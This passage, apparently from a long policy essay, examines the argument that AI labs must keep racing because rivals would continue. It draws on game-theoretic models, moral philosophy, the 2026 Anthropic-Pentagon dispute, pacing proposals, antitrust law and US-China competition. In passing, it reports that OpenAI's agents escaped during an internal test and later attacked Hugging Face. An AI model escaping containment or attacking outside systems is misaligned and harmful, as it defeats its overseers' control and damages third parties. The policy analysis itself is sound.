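| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

When one lab almost stops, the risk falls from 75% to 57%, which contradicts the conclusion that withdrawal doesn't help. About 14 of those 18 percentage points come from removing the lab's own contribution to the danger, since the risk would have fallen to about 61% even if its rivals had kept spending 50%. The other four or so come from the rivals slowing down. But the total reduction is only 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone, which supports the premise that rivals will continue.

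When one lab holds back a little, its rivals may slow down or speed up. Each rival has a better chance of the prize and so more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. With three or more labs, however, an extra month's lead also becomes more effective, which is a reason to speed up. With *N* labs, the rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a lab would be worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less. This threshold is zero with two labs, so the other lab always slows down. With three labs it is 3, the ratio that Gan assumes, so a little restraint by one lab doesn't change the others' pace. With four labs it is 8.

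A complete departure does slightly better than near-total restraint. With two racing labs instead of three, each spends 11% of its computing power on capability research, the race takes about 28 months and the risk is 53%. Gan assumes the industry's total danger at any given pace stays the same, as though the two remaining labs had taken over the third one's share. The risk still falls because each lab takes into account half of the danger it creates instead of a third, and has only one rival to beat.

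These results all depend on Gan's assumed inputs. If a head start mattered half as much, the risk would be 49% with nobody holding back. Gan also assumes that the labs set their pace once and keep to it. A voluntary promise to go slowly wouldn't hold, since each lab would gain by speeding up again. The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't limit speed.

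Two other assumptions in Gan's model matter more for the race objection. All the labs are equally careful, and nobody takes over the chips, engineers or customers of a lab that holds back. The model therefore doesn't cover the case where an unusually careful lab leaves and a reckless one hires its staff. It does show that withdrawal can be useful even if other labs continue, because the withdrawing lab may have been a large part of the danger.

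### "Someone else will do it"

Philosophers debated replacement decades before frontier AI existed. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams described George, a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague tells him the research will go on regardless. If George refuses, the post will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the work with more zeal.

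Williams stipulated that the first two premises of the race objection hold in George's case. If only results matter, George should take the job. Williams doubted that he should. He argued that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, and that George would have to set aside the convictions on which he has built his life to follow a theory that ignores this. This argument defends George's refusal, but the refusal still does harm, because the weapons research will go faster without him. An engineer who leaves a careful AI company to avoid complicity may have to accept a similar result.

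Jonathan Glover took up a related excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is still responsible for a fraction of the harm. That is a good reply to an engineer who says that one person's work on a huge model hardly matters, but it doesn't help George, whose refusal would make things worse.

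Derek Parfit came closer to George's problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined two people who shoot a third at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed the victim, so neither killer made a difference. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself. By this reasoning, three AI companies can't all excuse themselves on the grounds that the other two would continue. Each may be right that the danger would remain if it withdrew, but together they create that danger and could avoid it.

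Parfit still thought replacement could matter. In another of his examples, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself. Parfit thought you should save the ten. A careful engineer whose replacement would be equally careful has a similar reason to work on something nobody else would do. If the replacement would be reckless, the same reasoning favours staying. So Parfit's argument about sets of acts explains what the companies do wrong as a group, but it doesn't show that any one of them would improve matters by leaving.

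George knows who will replace him and how that chemist will behave, but companies have to guess, and they seldom find out afterward. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 is an exception, because court records and public statements show part of what happened next.

### Anthropic refuses two military uses

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop all but two restrictions, which barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The company thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers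 hadn't foreseen how much surveillance AI would make possible.

This was a narrow withdrawal. Anthropic wanted to keep supplying Claude for everything else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" and gave it three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threat to compel Anthropic suggests he didn't think the other vendors were perfect substitutes.

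Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3, but on March 4 his under secretary for research, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

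Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism of the government, but added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing military tasks, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

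Both rulings can stand because the statute in the California case requires a hostile motive, while the appeals court held that the 2018 supply chain security law in its case doesn't (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed several pro-executive rulings since 2018.

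### What the Pentagon replaced

Michael told reporters that by September 10 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Claude, including everything on Maven, a military data system built by the contractor Palantir. He also claimed that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael had negotiated against Anthropic and written the memo that justified excluding it, so he isn't a neutral judge.

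Another official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's platform, which didn't allow users to build agents or connect the AI to their email, so we can infer little from the comparison about the models or how hard Claude was to replace.

The switch took more than six months, a long time in AI, but the military could keep using Claude in the meantime. The refusal therefore did little to delay military AI in general. Anthropic had never asked for such a delay, since it objected to only two uses.

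It is much less clear that the Pentagon found another supplier for those two uses. OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance, no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On paper, the first two limits are close to the ones that led to Anthropic's exclusion, and the third is an addition. If the limits work, the Pentagon changed suppliers but did not get from OpenAI what Anthropic had refused to provide.

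There are reasons to doubt that they work as well. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He had an interest in criticizing a rival that had just taken his customer, but OpenAI has an equally obvious interest in describing its limits as firm. The Pentagon also uses Grok, and its policy since January has been to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so another company may have accepted terms that Anthropic rejected. The court records and OpenAI's statement don't show whether the military has used any of these models for the two purposes.

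This case supports the race objection's premise that rivals will continue, since OpenAI signed a deal the same day. The premise that rivals will be less careful is harder to judge. If OpenAI's limits are as strong as Anthropic's, the switch made little difference to the risk from the two uses. If they are weaker, Anthropic's refusal moved the work to a less careful supplier, which would support the second premise too.

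Anthropic lost only some of its influence. It told the California court that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and one of its partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. But officials kept discussing Claude Mythos Preview with the company. News reports in April said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model, whose hacking abilities no rival had yet matched. The government could do without Anthropic more easily where ChatGPT was a good substitute.

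The refusal also won support from OpenAI and Google employees, who filed a brief on Anthropic's side in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic's example may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish similar limits four months after the dispute, though OpenAI might have wanted them anyway.

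The next supplier to refuse will probably have less leverage. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, and the Pentagon now keeps several, so it can drop one more easily. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the September ruling, worried that the company replacing Anthropic would face this choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). If she is right, even a replacement that starts out as careful as Anthropic has a strong reason to become less careful.

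## When competing companies can slow down together

In Gan's model, one lab nearly stopping achieved only about a quarter of what the same limit would have achieved on all three labs. Companies that worry about the danger therefore have a good reason to slow down together, but each has to trust that the others are actually slowing down.

### A race with a moving safety threshold

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh looked at firms that could stop only once and for good. Their later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets two firms speed up and slow down as they like. The firms care only about profit, and no government forces them to do anything. The model has these parts:

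- Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time.
- A safety threshold rises at a constant rate *g*, which is between 0 and 1. It represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle so far.
- There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster may happen, which would end both firms' profits for good.
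- A firm's own racing makes its profit grow at rate *α*, and its rival's racing makes that profit shrink at rate *β*. *α* is larger than *β*, so both firms earn more if both advance.

The calculation is simplest if the yearly risk above the threshold, or *hazard*, is a constant *λ*. Suppose each firm starts exactly at the threshold and discounts future profits at a rate *r*.

1. If both keep pace with the threshold, their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*) without risk. Each dollar of current yearly profit is then worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).
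2. If both race, their profits grow at *α* − *β*, but the hazard works like an extra discount. Each dollar is worth 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)).
3. Joint pacing is therefore worth more than joint racing when

*λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

If *g* is 0.5 and *α* − *β* is 0.10, profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race and 5% when both pace. Pacing is then the better choice if racing carries a risk of more than 5% a year.

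Firms that prefer joint pacing may still fail to achieve it. When *λ* is below 5%, either firm can do better than joint pacing by racing, however its rival responds, so pacing can't last. Above 5% it can last, because a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same, but joint racing can last too. If a firm has a small lead over a rival that will race no matter what, slowing to the threshold's pace avoids the danger only until the rival catches up. The leader also gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of growth with no compensation from a slower rival, so slowing down alone makes sense only if *λ* is higher than (1 − *g*)*α*. This cutoff is 15% if *α* is 0.30 and *β* is 0.20.

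| Yearly risk above the threshold | What both firms prefer | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing | Racing only |
| 5% to 15% | Pacing | Racing or pacing |
| Above 15% | Pacing | Pacing only |

In the middle range, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that never will earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. But each firm would be glad to slow down if it expected the other to do so, so this isn't quite the prisoner's dilemma that Martin thinks the companies see themselves in. Credible reassurance might be enough to get both to slow down.

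If the yearly chance of disaster is below 5%, reassurance doesn't help, because the firms would rather race even if they could sign a binding agreement not to. The public might still want them to slow down, since Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits. For example, shareholders may accept a 2% yearly chance of disaster even though the people it would kill would not.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because firms that keep to the threshold then give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 2% and 6%. Restraint is harder if both firms start far above the threshold, because safety would take so long to catch up that they prefer to keep racing.

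The model assumes that both firms know where the threshold is and how high the risk is. Real companies don't know either, and they disagree. A company that estimates the risk at 2% has little reason to match the restraint of a rival that estimates it at 10%.

### Models that rivals can't see

AI companies often use a new system internally before they release it, so their rivals learn about it late. In another version of the model, firms see each other's capabilities only after a lag of *L* years. A firm can therefore race in secret for *L* years and gain a lead worth (1 − *g*)*L* years of full-speed work before its rival responds. With a six-month lag and *g* at 0.5, the lead is three months.

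When the risk is higher, joint pacing can last with a longer lag. With the same numbers as before and a discount rate of 15%, it can last at a yearly risk of 5.5% only if the lag is no longer than about six months. At a yearly risk of 6%, the limit is about a year, and at 15% or more, pacing can last whatever the lag. If the lag is too long, the firms are in a real prisoner's dilemma, because both would still prefer to pace but each would gain by cheating.

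In this version, an AI model creates risk only after deployment, but OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. If unreleased models are dangerous too, a company has less to gain by racing in secret, but the public is at risk before anyone outside the company knows.

### Evaluators, waiting periods and caps

Amodei's plan of September 2026 has three steps, which don't have to be taken in order. Frontier companies would admit *embedded evaluators*, the outsiders with employee-like access whose independence Karpf doubts. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. The United States and other democracies would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

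In November Amodei outlined US legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes some of the details. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, not only before selling it. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but it would have to follow a defined procedure.

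Embedded evaluators can shorten the lag because they see a model before its release, though they don't slow anybody down by themselves. Fudenberg and Koh suggest this role for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models. This helps only if rivals learn what the evaluators find, and a company that admits evaluators may not want them to talk to its competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let evaluators in, but Mowshowitz writes that neither seems to have given them the same access as employees, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Amodei cites as a precedent the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept them only because the government requires it and can impose very large fines.

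A waiting period limits speed directly. Amodei suggests making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide distributions and rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

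A 14-day wait, which Anthropic is testing, would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks if the company kept it up throughout. Postponing a large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The delays from a wait add up because it applies to each new model, whereas researchers can do a lot of other work during a single postponement.

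Two months is far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to spend on alignment. Longer waits or other limits would have to provide the rest of that time. Lifland thinks even a year or two is too little. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any purely American slowdown could provide.

He would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector can measure how much computing a company uses without judging whether a model is safe. But a cap also slows harmless research, and it has to be tightened regularly as better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

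Amodei favours capability thresholds, under which a company couldn't train or deploy a model that reached a certain level unless its safety and security had improved to match. This is closer to what the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, where they go no faster than safety allows. But somebody has to decide when a model has reached a threshold. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives the example of a model that can exploit software flaws unaided at a certain success rate. The company would then need specified alignment certifications before going further.

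Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, but given the current state of risk assessment, he doubts the government can use it without making contested judgment calls. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to break its Zero Energy network, but two did. Officials who set a threshold could misjudge it just as badly.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI develop AI models, and Nvidia makes AI chips.

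Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of the text, which sets out four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team makes sure the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

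Trump called the accord "morally binding", but breaking it has no consequences, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, complained that companies can "define what counts as safety". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can choose its own examiner, so it is hard for a rival to know how far to trust a clean report.

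The accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so a company could keep every promise in it and still race. The auditors report to the company's own board, not to the other signatories, so the audits do little to shorten the lag. The accord is also weaker than Amodei's first step, because an auditor who assesses a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator who works there permanently.

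It may still help make later rules possible. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) describes the endorsement of outside evaluators as a change of position. Officials had distrusted such groups because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. The signed text also says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

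### The antitrust obstacle

If the six companies had agreed to slow down, they might have broken the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and bare agreements to limit output, are illegal *per se*, which means courts accept no justification for them. Courts judge other collaborations under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

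Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output. A collective promise to slow down would look much worse than a joint investment in safety research by companies that each set their own timetable. Existing laws on joint research give only partial protection.

Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited the case as a reason to doubt that agencies may weigh harm to competition against other benefits, such as safety.

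Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an exemption at the same time. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google.

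Lehane is probably right about companies talking to each other. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes sharing information about flaws, misuse and incidents from coordinating the pace of development. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns, and they could say something similar about AI. Coordinating a slowdown is much riskier under antitrust law. Fudenberg and Koh's remedy is difficult because rivals would need to know about each other's unreleased models, and Mondaq considers information about capabilities sensitive. An evaluator might get around this by telling rivals only whether a company has stayed within a limit.

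Most of the Chamber's experts opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. Little such guidance exists. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and hadn't replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

A company can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The department relaunched this service in July 2026, but four weeks later it withdrew one of its letters from 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). Private parties can still sue even if the department doesn't withdraw its letter. One lawsuit already accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow progress, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

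Two approaches could avoid most of these problems. One firm could slow down on its own and wait to see whether its rival followed, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, without signing anything. That might work between two companies that can observe each other, though a plaintiff could still argue that their public statements amounted to an agreement. Congress could instead limit how fast all companies move. A company that obeys the law hasn't made a deal with its competitors, so antitrust law is less of an obstacle to this approach than to a private agreement.

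### Would the rules protect the leaders?

Amodei also thinks regulation would be the most effective method, because it would cover companies that refuse to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him on this and concludes that he wants the government to organise a cartel. It argues that new companies couldn't afford to comply, and that the real target might be open models, which compete with Anthropic's products. The leaders could also spend less on training without fear of being overtaken.

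The article compares evaluators to the published rates that railway cartels once lobbied for, which let members catch anyone who secretly charged less. The comparison is good because Fudenberg and Koh's firms restrain each other as cartel members do, by watching for cheating and threatening to retaliate. But pacing would give the public some protection from disaster, if the danger is real, whereas a railway cartel gave its customers nothing in return for higher prices.

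Smaller competitors have similar complaints. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. AI Central points out that companies that help set a safety threshold can also influence when a rival's model passes it. Karpf objects that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

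Removing open models could also hurt defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company couldn't use Claude to analyse the attack because of Claude's safeguards, according to The American Conservative. Hugging Face used GLM, an open model, instead.

Some of Amodei's proposals are hard to explain as self-protection. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas and AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the regulations. A company that mainly wanted to protect itself would more likely ask for a single lenient national law and immunity from lawsuits.

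The charge also applies to some rules more than others. Audits and risk reports have large fixed costs, which big companies can bear more easily than small ones. But a speed limit at the frontier constrains the leader first. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the weaker firm races until it catches up while the leader waits or slows down, so the leader loses its advantage.

Lawmakers could reduce the burden on new companies by applying the rules only to the largest developers, though this wouldn't prove that the motive was innocent. Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, also wanted to leave small firms out of the trade associations he proposed during the Great Depression to keep prices high. A speed limit would also stop a newcomer that had caught up with the leaders from passing them with a better model.

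### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists have slowed down together before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers around the world to put off certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the feared harms failed to appear.

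The pause lasted about seven months and applied to a few kinds of experiment, so it was more like one of Amodei's waiting periods than a halt to all biological research.

Conditions were also much easier than they are in AI. Relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, and most depended on public grants, so the main funder could enforce its guidelines by withholding money. Researchers were rewarded mainly with credit for discoveries, which they could get only by publishing, so they had little to gain from keeping a result secret. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, *α* was low and the lag was short. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 appeal, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, after the pause ended.

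AI companies would have to show restraint with money already at stake. Homeland Security News Wire argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. It gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that restraint is more common than people in the field assume. Besides recombinant DNA, she pointed to human cloning, geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccines against strep A, which US regulators kept out of human trials for decades. She concluded that people often don't pursue technologies that seem to have great economic value.

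Her examples are good evidence against the fatalism that Martin found in the industry, but weaker evidence that competing companies will agree to hold back. Human cloning promises little profit, and few companies were racing to sell it. Nuclear power is closer to AI, because it was worth a lot of money and many countries still built less of it than they could have. But high costs, regulators and public opposition did most to slow it down, and the power companies often wanted to build more.

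## Rival states and the argument about China

Even if American companies overcame every obstacle to slowing down together, neither their agreement nor an American law would bind Chinese developers. The national version of the race objection is that if democracies slow down, an authoritarian state will build the most powerful AI first. It has four premises:

1. China is racing to build superintelligence.
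2. The American lead is so short that slowing down would lose it.
3. A Chinese victory would be worse than the extra risk of going fast.
4. Nobody could verify an agreement to slow down together.

If the fourth premise is false, the other three support negotiating as much as racing. Amodei accepts part of the argument. He opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he wants to slow down, so he must think the lead is long enough to give up some of it.

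### Is China racing?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is racing to reach superintelligence first. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they think China's public statements and behaviour don't obviously suggest that aim. They quote the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

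President Xi Jinping's statements fit this view. On a visit to the White House in September 2026, Xi described competition between the two economies as a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other, not one with winners and losers, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. People's Daily's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026) reports that Xi also said the two countries had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete. But a leader can easily say such things, whatever the country is doing.

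The actions of Chinese companies are better evidence. A government that expected its best models to bring it world dominance would be unlikely to let Moonshot publish the weights of Kimi K3. But publishing weights also helps a company that is behind win users from the leaders, and the company might stop once it caught up. This evidence also wouldn't reveal a secret state project. And companies that only want to match the latest American model will build superintelligence if the Americans do, whether or not anyone in Beijing planned it.

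Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talking about an AI race may help to start one. Officials who believe they are in a race treat caution as a way of losing and have less patience for public debate or for talks with the other side. The rival hears them and speeds up, which seems to confirm their belief. American officials have said many things that a Chinese planner could take as evidence of a race. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI, and President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

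Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the public does and gain from policies that favour racing. That is a reason to check the companies' claims, but it doesn't make them false. Quieter language also wouldn't remove the commercial reasons to compete. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz supports restricting chip exports to China but thinks that an aggressively adversarial framing makes a good outcome less likely.

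### How long is the lead?

In September Trump said the American lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people say two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He gave no source for the figures, which he used to explain why the US shouldn't share its technology.

Other estimates are shorter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. AISI's July 2026 figure is a gap of 4 to 7 months between the best open-weight models and closed ones, but it covers only hacking. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the figure is a fair guide to what China's companies have released. It could overstate or understate the US lead, because developers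 in both countries have unreleased models. A lead of six months to a year seems most likely.

It isn't clear whether the lead is growing. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that China's best AI chips were much less capable than America's and falling further behind. Yet AISI found that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed since 2025. Chinese developers may be making up for worse chips by using better methods or by learning from American models.

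The second possibility would weaken the race objection. *America First*, a Substack essay, raises the question of how much releases by non-American labs depend on what American models can already do in public. If they depend on it heavily, slowing the American companies would slow the others too. Suppose the US has a six-month lead and halves its pace for a year. If Chinese developers keep their usual pace, the lead is gone by the end of the year. If half of their progress depends on American releases, they slow down by a quarter, and the US still has a three-month lead. The essay describes this dependence as speculation, and nobody seems to have measured it.

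Even a short lead allows some caution. A six-month lead is long enough for the two-month delay that Lifland expects from Amodei's waiting period, but not for the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, unless China slows down as well.

### How bad would it be to lose?

Amodei fears that a powerful AI would let an autocratic government repress its own people and dominate others. In an essay on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, he warned that China could take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything", as 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* reports. Rendall and colleagues think the fear of lasting totalitarian rule is reasonable, but point out that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator in the United States. Scher and colleagues expect that, on the present course, one to ten people would control the first superintelligence.

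The enmity variable *e* from the 2013 race model helps to show what the disagreement is about. For an American official, *e* is 0 if a Chinese victory would be as good as an American one, and 1 if it would be as bad as a disaster. Let *r* be the chance of disaster, whoever wins, and *w* the chance that the US wins. The expected value of a policy is then

(1 − *r*)(1 − *e*(1 − *w*)).

Suppose that at full speed the US has a 90% chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 30%, while at a slower pace the figures are 60% and 15%. Full speed is the better choice only if *e* is above 0.56, that is, only if the official thinks a Chinese victory would be more than half as bad as a disaster that could kill everyone. But if slowing down only cut the risk from 12% to 10%, full speed would be better for any *e* above 0.07. Two people who agree about the Chinese government can therefore disagree about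 racing because they differ on how dangerous AI is and how much time would help. A Chinese official can do the same calculation with the countries reversed, and if both decide to race, neither gets the 90% chance of winning that made racing attractive.

The "triple risk" in the title of Rendall and colleagues' paper is the risk of losing the race, starting a war, or losing control of AI altogether. They think war could become more likely for several reasons. Governments might hand decisions about nuclear weapons to AI to save time. AI can't be counted like missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength. A country that expected to fall permanently behind might attack while it still could. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, which the two powers might fight over anyway.

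Some scholars are less worried about a first strike. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that in a crisis, a government could still act on the fear of a first strike, even if the fear was mistaken.

### Keep the lead and hold back the chips

Amodei would use the lead to make room for caution and protect it by continuing to keep advanced chips out of China. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies already have far more computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering this advantage. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, said that the most significant factor the US can control is access to advanced chips and the tools for making them.

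CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, as saying in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips. Liang also said that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. His statements fit Feith's account of the chips, though he may have had reason to overstate the problem.

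The policy is hard to sustain. The US has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. On November 16, 2026, it tightened the rules to stop Chinese firms from using more advanced chips through data centres in other countries. That same week, Trump suggested that the US could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the best, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

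Chip controls also make it harder to persuade China that a slowdown is about safety. After Amodei's September essay, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development" and keep an American monopoly, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This is at least partly true, because the plan is meant to preserve the American lead. Amodei could answer that the plan would limit American companies first, but a Chinese official would notice that the US could lift those limits whenever it chose, while China still wouldn't have the chips.

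Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a more ambitious version in 2024, in which the US would race far ahead, "cash in" part of its lead to do extra alignment work, and then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China wouldn't attack first and that the American government, after winning the race, would choose to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

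### Pause first, then negotiate

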